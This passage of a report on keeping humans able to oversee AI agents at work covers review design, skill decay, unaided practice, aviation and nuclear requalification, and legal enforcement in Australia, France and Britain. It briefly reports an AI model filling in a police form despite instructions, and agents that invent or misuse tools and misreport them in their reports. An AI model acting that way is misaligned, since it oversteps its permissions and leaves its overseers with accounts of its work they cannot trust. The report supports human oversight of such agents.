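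| Schedule unaided practice | One day in ten without the agent | Common in aviation and nuclear power, but untested for office agents |
| Give feedback and training | The trainee sees how often he asked for a full answer | Feedback tested on fractions, with modest results |
| Instruct | "Check carefully" | Failed to remove automation bias in older research |

### Keeping tasks from the agent

Sadowski advises safety officers to consider eliminating an AI system that is unnecessary or works no better than people or ordinary software. His example is a camera system that shuts off machinery when it recognises that someone has entered a restricted area. A door with a switch might be safer. Likewise, the accounts department has no reason to give an agent the invoices that its fixed program can already settle.

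Elimination is harder to justify when the agent does the job well. If it mislabels fewer prescriptions than the pharmacists do, removing it would hurt customers. An employer can still reserve part of a task for people. For example, the trainee could do reconciliations by hand until he can pass a test without the agent, while the clerk uses it.

Some tasks are poorly suited to delegation because checking the result takes as long as doing the work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced people's overreliance on AI only if checking its answer took less effort than solving the problem. If Maria has to reread the whole file to check the agent's valuation of a flood claim, she will probably skim it. If her employer can't make the check easier and a wrong valuation could hurt someone, she should value the claim herself.

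### Limiting what the agent can do

A limit works best when the employer builds it into the agent's permissions. Anthropic had told its model not to submit anything destructive, but the model could still fill in a police form. If an accounts agent's login doesn't allow it to change bank details, it can't change them, however it interprets its instructions.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend specifying which actions need approval, so that people's attention goes to decisions that need human judgement. But Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed that approval is the weaker kind of limit. A firm that responds to every risk by adding another approval will tire its reviewers and may catch fewer errors. Blocking an action outright or holding each payment for a day takes none of the reviewers' attention, and the delay gives the firm time to recall a mistaken payment.

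Automatic checks can also catch errors that people miss. A rule requiring the invoice and delivery note to carry the same order number would have stopped the payment based on the wrong month's delivery.

### Redesigning the review

To reduce anchoring, an employer can have workers record their own answer before they see the agent's (pre-commitment). *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this with 199 people recruited online, who chose which ingredient to replace in pictured meals to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right about three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and reasons immediately. Others had to commit to an answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions because they make people think before they accept an answer.

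When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion identified the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those with a forcing design and 49% for those working without AI. Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong answers. Making people commit to an answer before seeing the suggestion worked no better than making them wait for it or click to see it. Across all the questions, people did better with the AI than without it, whichever design they used.

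Participants disliked the forcing designs less than later papers often suggest. They rated these designs as more complex but were not significantly less willing to use them often. However, the people who liked a design most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so an employer who chooses a review screen based on staff preference may choose a less safe one.

Pre-commitment might help Daniel more than it helped these participants, because he knows the drugs. Writing down each dose also gives him practice, so those ten seconds help preserve both his skill and his oversight. The clerk would be redoing the whole job if she worked out every payment, but she could work out a random one in ten and every payment above a certain size.

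Forcing designs can also fail. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. An employer should run a seeded-error test before and after introducing a forcing design to check whether it works.

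Agents often present a plan before they act, which gives people another chance to catch mistakes. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load, though participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Asking both kinds may not have helped, and may even have made things worse. One good question therefore seems better than a long checklist, but a question that makes people think in an experiment may get automatic answers once they have seen it many times at work.

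Mitchell and colleagues also recommend batch review, in which a person reviews the changes together after the agent finishes a logical unit of work. The higher rejection rate for Claude Code's whole plans gives batch review some indirect support. The clerk could review all of one supplier's invoices beside their delivery notes. The agent must not release any payment until she has finished.

None of these designs works unless the person checking has enough time. If the clerk has 300 payments to approve in a four-hour morning, she has 48 seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, she can check only 120. Her employer can give her fewer payments, add staff, or decide openly that nobody will check the other 180.

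### Rotation, breaks and unaided practice

Breaks and rotation limit the hours people spend approving agents' actions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving workers between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI, and sharing long or high-stakes oversight among several people. These measures still work when an overseer's judgement is failing because they don't depend on it. A tired clerk may not notice that she needs a break, but she will still get one if it is scheduled. This is a good reason to rank scheduling above training.

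Unaided practice needs a timetable as well, and research on skill decay gives a rough guide. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 papers on trained skills that people had stopped using. Losses were slight within a day and averaged 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person would do worse after such a gap than about 92% of people did before it. Skills declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demanded accuracy than on those that demanded speed.

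Reconciling a ledger is a mental task that demands accuracy, so the skill is among those more vulnerable to loss. But these studies concerned skills that people had stopped using altogether. A clerk with fifteen years' experience who still handles a few hard cases will probably lose her skill more slowly. The research supports regular practice but doesn't establish whether she needs a day a week or a day a month. An employer can find that out by testing her repeatedly without the AI agent.

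### Feedback, training and instructions

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested measures designed to prevent deskilling in a trial where 704 people practised fraction problems and then took a test without AI. Most had an assistant that gave guidance by default and full answers only on request. Between problems, some participants saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning.

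Participants given feedback alone asked for the full answer on 13% of practice problems and scored 67% on the final test, compared with 18% and 62% for those who had the assistant and no feedback. Feedback seemed particularly useful for stopping people from asking for one full answer after another. The benefit for test scores is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval just includes no effect.

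A different group earned more points for correct answers if they had used less help. They used the assistant less but did no better on the test. A bonus for avoiding the agent may therefore reduce its use without improving workers' skills.

The assistant's default behaviour may have mattered too. Participants who used the assistant without feedback did not score significantly worse than people who had practised without AI, and Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for a full answer discouraged people from seeking one. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people used AI more when requests cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once they no longer had it. A vendor could therefore have an agent offer trainees a hint first. This would be a design change, so it would rank above feedback.

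Training is most useful when it is specific. A reviewer who knows that the agent sometimes opens the wrong month's delivery can check the date. Mitchell and colleagues also want people to learn to notice when their attention is flagging. But training has limits, because automation bias persisted despite it in the research Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

Telling the clerk to stay alert ranks last because it depends on the attention that is failing. She can't decide to stay vigilant all day any more than she can decide not to get tired. The instruction also doesn't change the number of approvals or the layout of the screen. If she misses something, her employer can use the written instruction to blame her.

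### Manual flying in aviation

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because pilots who usually fly on autopilot still have to take over when it fails. According to LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*, a copy of the federal rule, US airline captains need a proficiency check from a government inspector or an approved check pilot every 12 months. Every six months, they need either a check or an approved simulator course. Another rule, in eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, requires pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days.

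The UK CAA's *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking* requires flight crews to be checked every six months on normal, abnormal and emergency procedures. The European Commission has allowed authorities in the EU to approve "evidence-based training" in place of the earlier checks. This training emphasises learning over formal checking and prepares crews for unexpected situations.

Pilots have to demonstrate their competence, but regulators mostly let airlines decide how much pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights. *Flightpath Management* (2022), nonbinding guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, encourages airlines to let pilots periodically hand-fly whole departures and arrivals, and potentially entire flights, if the captain judges the conditions suitable. It makes the airline and the pilot jointly responsible for proficiency, and advises against hand-flying quotas, such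 as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) also makes only recommendations, including that airlines carefully assess when pilots should practise hand flying on commercial flights. It recommends that airlines monitor flight data to see whether this leads to larger or more frequent deviations, and adjust their policies. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height.

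Aviation's rules are much firmer than the evidence that they work. The FAA based its guidance on accidents and incidents, which can show that weak manual skills contributed to a crash but not how many crashes practice has prevented. It also warns that pilots know many of the standard exercises so well that their performance may not reveal their skill. It recommends unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. Accident reports link errors in abnormal events to weak mental skills, which is consistent with the simulator study of airline pilots. Office workers likewise need practice at judging unusual cases more than they need practice at typing.

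### Requalification in nuclear power plants

The US rules for nuclear reactor operators are stricter. To stay active under eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, a power reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before returning.

Every operator also takes back-to-back requalification programmes of up to 24 months each, with a written examination and an annual operating test. Under the standard programme, operators rehearse some events every year, such as loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, and they can do so on a simulator that closely resembles their plant. Supervisors or training staff also observe their work, and an operator who does badly enters an accelerated programme.

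The plant usually gives the tests, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve the programme and can ask to see the test papers. Since 1987, the Commission has also had the power to examine operators itself instead of accepting the plant's results, according to the Federal Register (1994). This outside check matters because a plant that is short of staff has a reason to pass people.

The rules specify exactly how much practice is required, but they don't give evidence that seven shifts work better than five or ten. A regulator could hardly exempt half its reactor operators from testing to find out. The good safety record of a plant or an airline also reflects better equipment and many other rules.

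### What an office can borrow

Both precedents come from operational safety regulation, which protects passengers and the public, so a representative can't cite them as duties that an insurer owes to Maria. They also depend on licences and simulators. An airline can't use a pilot whose check has lapsed, but nobody licenses accounts clerks, and most offices don't have a simulator.

Office workers can practise on real cases more easily than reactor operators can. An operator can't practise a real loss of coolant, but Maria can value last year's flood claims again and compare her figures with the settlements. Old files are a cheap way to practise if somebody has confirmed the right answers. They may be better than current work for practising unusual cases, because her employer can choose the hard ones.

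An office can also copy the rule about returning to work. If the clerk has done no reconciliations for six months, she could work beside a colleague for her first week before anyone relies on her to take over from the agent. The firm could copy the outside check by having another branch or an auditor set the test, so that the manager who needs her back at work doesn't decide whether she has passed.

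### The cost of an unaided day

Suppose a claims assessor handles 20 cases a day with an agent and 12 without it. Over ten days, she would complete 200 cases with the agent and 120 without it. If she works one of those ten days unaided, she completes 192 (9 × 20 + 12), which is 4% fewer than with the agent every day. Her employer still gets 72 of the 80 extra cases the agent makes possible.

The general formula is:

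*share of output lost = share of days unaided × (1 − unaided output ÷ aided output)*

The loss grows as the agent gets faster, but it can't exceed the share of time spent on practice.

| Cases a day with the agent | Ten days with the agent | With one unaided day | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 192 | 4% |
| 40 | 400 | 372 | 7% |
| 60 | 600 | 552 | 8% |

Practice on old files produces no new work, so spending one full day in ten on it would reduce output by 10%. If practice is delayed until the assessor is so rusty that she can do only 6 cases a day unaided, working unaided one day in ten would reduce her output by 7% instead of 4%, assuming she does 20 cases a day with the agent.

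These figures leave out the errors that practice prevents, because nobody has measured them for office agents. They are also based on an assumed one day in ten. Reactor operators must work at least seven shifts a quarter, or about one working day in nine, but that doesn't show that an assessor needs a similar amount.

The employer should absorb this lost output, because it chose the agent and gains most of the extra output. EU safety law also forbids employers to make workers pay for safety measures. But an employer can shift the burden to workers without charging them. If the assessor's target stays at 200 cases, she will have to make up the missing eight by skipping lunch or checking less carefully on the other nine days. The target has to fall to 192, and any bonus tied to it has to change as well, so that the practice meant to protect her oversight doesn't put more pressure on her.

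### Blame for errors nobody could catch

When Daniel approves a wrong label, the record has his name on it, but it probably won't show how many labels he had to approve that hour or that the vendor's screen hid the original prescription. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The overseer takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and the people who chose it.

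A nominal overseer can therefore be worse than none, because the pharmacy relies on a check that barely works and has someone to discipline when the check fails. Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers should have the expertise to judge the work and should not benefit from approving it, and that employers should remove targets that reward volume over scrutiny.

The FAA holds pilots responsible for the flight path at all times, but they can disconnect the autopilot, and their airlines have to train and test them. The clerk may be held just as responsible with only 48 seconds to check each payment and no authority to stop the agent. Her representative could ask the employer to put in writing which errors she has to catch, how long she has for each check, and what she can do if the work arrives too fast.

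Seeded-error tests can protect workers from unfair blame. If a pharmacy knows that its team misses 40% of planted errors, it should expect some real errors to get through, and it can't fairly treat the next one as one pharmacist's carelessness. Reviewers can still be at fault, for example if they have ample time but approve a hundred labels unread. Good working conditions make that fault easier to establish.

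### Whether checking still pays as agents improve

Every measure that keeps people involved takes time, and agents are improving fast. An objection to these measures is that human checking will add less and less, so employers will pay for a safeguard they no longer need.

The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose the pharmacy's agent improves until it mislabels only one prescription in 1,000, and the pharmacy fills 1,000 a week. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each label and catches 60% of errors would work more than eight hours a week to prevent about three errors every five weeks. If the reviewer also mistakenly changes one correct label in 1,000, that adds about one error a week, which is more than the review prevents, so customers would be safer if nobody reviewed the labels.

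Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone. Work cited in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) attributes this to people following the AI's recommendations even when their own judgement would have been better.

However, agents' reliability is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite a July 2026 conference paper by Yin and colleagues, who found that improving models' reasoning increased tool hallucination, in which a model invents tools or misuses and misreports real ones. A better agent could therefore make fewer mistakes overall but more that its report conceals. Some decisions also have no right answer. If warehouse staff want a supplier paid today and the finance director wants to wait, a person with authority has to choose.

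An employer should therefore measure the agent's error rate and the reviewers' catch rate for each kind of case, and keep human checks where they prevent enough harm. The pharmacy might check every label for dangerous drugs and only a random sample of the rest. If a reviewer disagreed with the agent, a second person would look at the prescription before anyone changed the label, so a false alarm would waste time instead of harming a customer.

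This would also reduce the number of people who need practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that people are often more capable when working with AI, but may be less capable when they have to work without it afterwards. It describes the field evidence for that loss as thin and contested. That makes regular unaided days for everyone hard to justify, but someone still has to audit the agent and take over if it fails. If two pharmacists in a team of ten practise for that job, and practice reduces their output by 4%, as it did for the claims assessor, the pharmacy loses 0.8% of its total output.

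## Enforcing the duty

Practice for two pharmacists might reduce a pharmacy's output by only 0.8%, but some employers won't accept even that loss until somebody makes them. Inspectors, worker representatives, unions and injured workers all have some power to force them. These powers work best against an employer who never assessed the risk or never consulted staff, and much less well against one whose staff have slowly become worse at the job.

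### Who can act

A safety inspector can usually enter a workplace, demand documents and question staff. If she finds a breach, she can issue an improvement notice, which gives the employer a deadline to fix it, or a prohibition notice, which stops an activity immediately. The regulator can also prosecute.

Prohibition notices are for urgent dangers. In Australia, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the inspector must reasonably believe that an activity involves a serious risk from "immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard". An accounts clerk's gradual loss of bookkeeping skill won't meet that test, but work at a chemical plant might if the operator on shift can't read the gauges.

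Health and safety representatives, whom workers elect, can act sooner because they are already on site. In most of Australia, a trained representative can issue a provisional improvement notice, which the employer must either follow or ask an inspector to review.

French works councils can delay a project but not veto it. Management must consult the council before introducing new technology or making major changes to working conditions. The Labour Code articles quoted in the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) give the council a right to precise written information, enough time to study it and a reasoned reply to its comments. If management goes ahead without meeting these requirements, the council can ask a judge to suspend the project. The council can sometimes appoint an expert, although *Déploiement de l'IA*, a commentary by the law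 firm CMS, finds judges more divided about experts than about consultation.

Workers can claim compensation only after an injury. Maria, the claims assessor who sleeps badly, would generally need a diagnosis and evidence that her job contributed to it. Tom has forgotten how to run a payroll but doesn't mind, so he has no injury to claim for. A draft European Parliament report would ease or even reverse the burden of proof for mental harm at work, according to Agence Europe's *Psychosocial risks at work*. If the burden were fully reversed, Maria's insurer would have to show that her job was not the cause.

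### Union inspection in New South Wales

The New South Wales Act on digital work systems will help union officials who hold entry permits from the state's Industrial Relations Commission to examine an AI agent. SafeWork NSW says these officials can already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach of safety law, including a digital one. But they can't see much of a digital system without a login. Once the new provisions start, they will be able to require the employer to give them "reasonable assistance".

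She will have to give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice and follow SafeWork NSW's guidelines. An employer who refuses to help without a reasonable excuse risks a fine of up to A$66,770 for a company or A$13,310 for an individual, according to Mallesons. Employers need not help if doing so would break a federal or state law. Either side can take a dispute to the Commission or call in an inspector.

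Business groups objected strongly that officials might read emails, payroll records and personnel files. Greenwood gives the example of a builder whose software holds everything in one portal, so an official looking into work allocation might also see the builder's profit margin on wages. Lander & Rogers adds that officials may need little evidence to suspect a breach. In *Heavy‑handed AI rules set to slug NSW business* (2026), the employers' group Business NSW asked the state government to give access only to SafeWork NSW's inspectors.

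The secretary of Unions NSW replied that responsible businesses have "nothing to fear", according to OHS Reps' *NSW passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*. That doesn't address the builder's concern, but the guidelines could address it by letting employers export only the relevant records. For the accounts department, these might be the agent's log for one month's invoices and the times the clerk approved them. Giving only inspectors access would protect more data, but workers would then have to wait for a busy regulator.

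An official could use such a log to see how fast people have to work. That would help Aisha, the engineer with 250 changes a day to review, but the log wouldn't show whether Maria can still value a flood claim.

### French rulings on AI tools

Works councils have won several early cases about AI. In one, a company asked its works council for an opinion on some new tools but began using them before the council had responded. Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a legal weekly, reports that the company called this an experiment that needed no consultation. On 14 February 2025, a judge in Nanterre suspended the tools until the consultation ended. According to CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, the judge regarded the pilot phase as a first implementation, partly because some of the tools had been in use for months. CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* reports that a court in Créteil suspended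 a press group's generative AI tools in July 2025.

The Nanterre court went further in January 2026, in a case against CS Group, an IT company with 2,241 employees. The company wanted to replace a program that stored employees' skills and generated CVs. The judge accepted its argument that the old program already used AI, but only two business units had used that program, whereas the new tools would cover everyone, and managers planned to use the data in annual appraisals. The judge ordered a consultation and suspended the tools in the meantime. Each order carried a penalty of €500 a day for at most 90 days, so defying both would have cost the company up to €90,000.

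Twelve days later, a Paris judge ruled against a works council that wanted an expert to examine Microsoft's Copilot 365, a chat assistant. Lost skill seems to have been an issue only in this case. According to CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important*, the judge would not presume that a "hypothetical" deskilling or loss of jobs would harm health. The company was running a four-month trial with volunteers, and the assistant wasn't meant for any particular task or post.

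A representative can offer the evidence the Paris council lacked by showing how an agent affects a particular task and particular people. For example, if an agent takes over reconciliation and the accounts staff can show that they reconciled 200 ledgers last year and three this year, a judge will find it harder to call the effect hypothetical.

### Convictions and notices elsewhere

In October 2023, an Australian court fined Court Services Victoria, which runs the state's courts, A$379,157 over conditions at the Coroners Court, where workers had faced traumatic material, high workloads and bullying. The organisation pleaded guilty and admitted having no adequate process for identifying psychological risks, according to WorkSafe Victoria's *Court body fined almost $380,000 for deadly work culture* (2023). The case followed a worker's suicide, but Mondaq's *WorkSafe's watchful eye* explains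 that the charges did not specifically concern her death.

In December 2025, Australia's Department of Defence became the first federal employer convicted of failing to manage psychosocial risks. It admitted it had not trained supervisors who used a performance management tool, and the court fined it A$188,000, as Hamilton Locke's *Department of Defence convicted for failing to manage psychosocial risks* reports.

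Regulators have also used notices against white-collar employers. In September 2025, SafeWork NSW issued a prohibition notice that halted a restructuring at the University of Technology Sydney, including meetings with about 800 staff. It lifted the notice three days later, after the university changed its plans, according to Culture Plus Consulting's *Psychosocial governance lessons from the UTS restructure that SafeWork NSW paused*. The regulator then ordered Macquarie University to consult staff and identify hazards in its own restructuring, according to the National Tertiary Education Union's *Macquarie University next to be pulled up for unsafe practices* (2025).

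In Britain, the HSE found the University of Birmingham in breach over work-related stress in December 2025, 20 months after a union complaint. According to the union's account, *HSE Confirms Material Breaches at U. of Birmingham Following Union Safety Concerns* (Birmingham UCU, 2025), the university had not followed its own stress policy, its risk assessments were inadequate, its limits on working hours did not work, and it had no effective monitoring. The HSE gave it until 30 September 2026 to correct these failings.

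None of these Australian or British cases concerned AI or workers' ability to catch a machine's errors. The closest to deskilling was a dispute between SafeWork NSW and the state's Department of Education. During a misconduct investigation, the department moved an employee of about 14 years to lower administrative duties. An inspector issued an improvement notice over how the department chose such duties, and the Industrial Relations Commission upheld it in 2026. According to Hamilton Locke's *Psychosocial improvement notices upheld against employer's disciplinary investigation system*, menial duties or too little work can create a psychosocial risk of "role underload". A clerk who only approves an AI agent's payments could make a similar argument, but it would have to be based on psychological harm, as SafeWork NSW's was, and not on the value of her bookkeeping.

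### How often anyone checks

Many employers have yet to recognise or assess psychosocial risks. ESENER 2024, EU-OSHA's survey of how employers manage safety, covered more than 41,000 workplaces in 30 countries. The agency's director warned that 25% of organisations still don't recognise that psychosocial risks exist (Eurogip, 2025). The other 75% may recognise these risks without assessing them. ISHN's *European survey* reports that in the 2014 edition, only 33% of EU workplaces with at least 20 workers had an action plan on stress, and 41% of all workplaces lacked enough information on how to assess psychosocial risks. The 2014 figures are old, and an employer with a stress plan may still have overlooked deskilling.

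Inspectors seldom visit to look for psychosocial risks. The Psychologist, a British professional magazine, found that 16 of the 14,000 proactive inspections planned in an HSE business plan would deal specifically with violence, aggression and stress. It also searched the HSE's records and found no successful prosecution over stress in ten years and no mention of stress in 29,777 enforcement notices. The search may have missed some cases, because the government told Parliament that the HSE issues notices about stress under general safety law and so can't count them (UK Parliament, *Health and Safety*, 2024).

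The HSE's threshold for prosecution is another obstacle to enforcement. According to Mondaq's *Workplace stress*, the HSE will consider prosecuting over stress if several employees have problems or there are wider organisational failings. Maria would therefore do better to complain with her colleagues than alone.

SafeWork NSW, the workplace safety regulator in New South Wales, has made psychosocial risk one of its four enforcement priorities for 2026–27. Holding Redlich reports that the regulator has committed to taking on about 20 specialist inspectors. But *Psychosocial safety at work not a 'soft issue'* (Woods, 2026) reports that the regulator received 1,476 requests for help with psychosocial harm in the second half of 2025. If the specialists handled all requests at that rate, each would receive about 12 new ones a month, and few would have time to learn how an insurer's AI claims agent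 works.

### An inspector visits Maria's insurer

Suppose Maria's insurer is in Sydney, and she and two other assessors complain that they spend all day forwarding an agent's decisions and dread the next breakdown. The inspector can rely on the existing duty to protect their psychological health. She might ask for these records before she arrives:

| What she requests | What would point to a breach | What an improvement notice could order |
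|---|---|---|
| The risk assessment for the agent | There is none, or nobody has reviewed it since the agent arrived | Assess workload, job content and loss of skill within a month |
| Minutes of meetings with assessors | Managers consulted nobody before introducing the agent | Consult the assessors and record how their views changed the plan |
| Decisions per assessor per hour | The target leaves less time than a proper check takes | Set a pace that allows the check |
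| Reports on last month's two-day failure | Managers saw that assessors couldn't cope and did nothing | Write a plan for the next failure and rehearse it |
| Training and practice records | Assessors must take over in a failure but never practise | Schedule unaided practice in working hours |
| The vendor's update notices | The agent changed twice and nobody reconsidered the risks | Review the assessment after each significant update |

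The inspector would also need sickness and complaint records, with names removed where possible, to connect the work with people's health. Then she could sit beside Maria and ask how Maria would find out that a valuation was wrong. If Maria says she would have to trust the agent, the inspector has learned something that may not be in the written procedure.

Test results on how many errors reviewers catch would matter less here, because a wrong flood valuation mostly costs money. They would be among the first things to request in Daniel's pharmacy, where a wrong label could put a customer in hospital.

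The inspector has to word the notice carefully. In the Education Department case, one part of the notice failed because the inspector agreed under cross-examination that the department's system for updating staff was adequate and that managers hadn't followed it. Finlaysons' *Making WHS Decisions that Matter* (2025) reports that the Commission also set aside a notice to an aged-care provider in a 2025 case about what was "reasonably practicable" and the inspector's state of mind. The insurer's inspector should therefore record why the whole arrangement is deficient, not just why Maria is unhappy.

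The insurer can also delay enforcement by applying for internal review, which suspends an improvement notice in New South Wales, according to FBEU's *Provisional Improvement Notice Received 03.10.2025* (2025). The Education Department received its notices in February 2024 and was still contesting them in 2026. Maria's team could lose much of the skill the notice was meant to protect after two more years without practice.

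### Problems of proof

An offence can cover a period of time, which helps because skill fades over months and an inspector may see only one afternoon. The Court Services Victoria case concerned conditions over almost three years. Dated records from the insurer would let an inspector establish conditions over a period too. If the insurer kept none, she can ask how it has been reviewing the risk.

The lack of a legal threshold is a more serious problem. An inspector can measure noise and compare it with a legal limit, but no law sets a minimum score for valuing flood claims. The inspector could use the employer's own standard instead. If an insurer requires new assessors to value eight out of ten test claims correctly, and its experienced staff now manage five, it can't easily argue that five is enough. *SafeWork NSW Names Psychosocial Risk an Enforcement Priority for 2026-27* (Iqbal, 2026)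 reports that codes of practice in New South Wales became legally enforceable in July 2026. Inspectors there now have firmer procedures to enforce, but they still have no numerical limit for loss of skill.

Causation matters most in compensation claims. Maria's insurer might blame her insomnia on a divorce or her mortgage, and might be right. To enforce a preventive duty, an inspector has to show a risk the employer should have foreseen, which is easier than proving causation. The Education Department complained that the inspector had treated one employee's experience as evidence of a hazard across the organisation, and the Commission upheld most of the notices anyway. But a claim of foreseeable risk still needs some evidence, as the Paris works council discovered. Evidence from the workplace, such as the two-day failure, is more useful than a general study of deskilling.

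Employers will also argue that a measure isn't reasonably practicable. If unaided practice cuts output by 4%, as in the earlier example, a profitable insurer will struggle to call it unaffordable. But the insurer might fairly say that nobody has shown that practising one day in ten works better than one day in thirty. An inspector could order the insurer to choose its own schedule, test whether it works and adjust it.

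The duty is harder to enforce against vendors. If the company that built the agent is in California, an inspector in Sydney probably can't make it redesign the approval screen. She can order the insurer to request a better screen, slow the work or stop using the agent for some claims. The insurer may reply that its contract keeps the agent's logs confidential. The New South Wales exemption for assistance that would break a law wouldn't cover breaking a contract, but the insurer could still cite the contract as a "reasonable excuse" for refusing a union official. The guidelines may settle when that excuse applies.

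### Compliance on paper

An employer's failure to consult workers or complete an assessment is much easier to prove than a worker's loss of skill. The Nanterre judge had to decide only whether CS Group should have consulted its works council before introducing AI, not whether the AI had harmed anyone there. In Birmingham, the HSE could ask the departments for their stress assessments and find that they hadn't completed them. To prove that the agent has made Maria less competent, an inspector would need to know how well she valued claims before it arrived, how well she values them now, and how much of the difference is due to the agent.

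Regulators therefore have good reason to pursue failures of process, which gives employers good reason to fix only those. Employers could do this without making their staff any better at their jobs. An insurer could download a template, write "deskilling: low risk, staff reminded to check carefully", hold a half-hour meeting and file the minutes. CS Group could hear its works council's objections, give reasons for rejecting them and launch both tools unchanged.

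The University of East London's case suggests that an improvement notice may change little. In 2021, after a union complaint, the HSE found the university in breach over work-related stress. It issued an improvement notice, then downgraded it to a less serious notification when the university appealed. In July 2026, staff reported the university again and said things had "got worse", according to Times Higher Education's *UEL reported to health and safety watchdog over workload concerns* (2026). That is the complainants' view, but it suggests that inspectors should return after enforcement action to check what happened.

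Regulators can refuse to accept written policies alone. In the Defence case, the federal regulator argued that policies reduce risks only if people follow them. The Education Department had a guideline that investigations should take three months, but one had lasted ten, and the Commission found the guideline inadequate without further safeguards. By the same reasoning, a rule that "a human reviews every decision" is a weak safeguard if the human has 48 seconds to review each one.

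Process duties are still worth enforcing because they can produce the evidence that is missing now. If the first notice requires the insurer to test its assessors without the agent, an inspector who returns a year later can compare two scores. Employers may avoid testing for fear that a bad result will be used against them. Inspectors can discourage this by treating a poor score, when it comes with a funded plan for practice, as a sign that the employer is managing the risk, and by asking harder questions of employers who rely on human review to prevent injuries but have never tested it.
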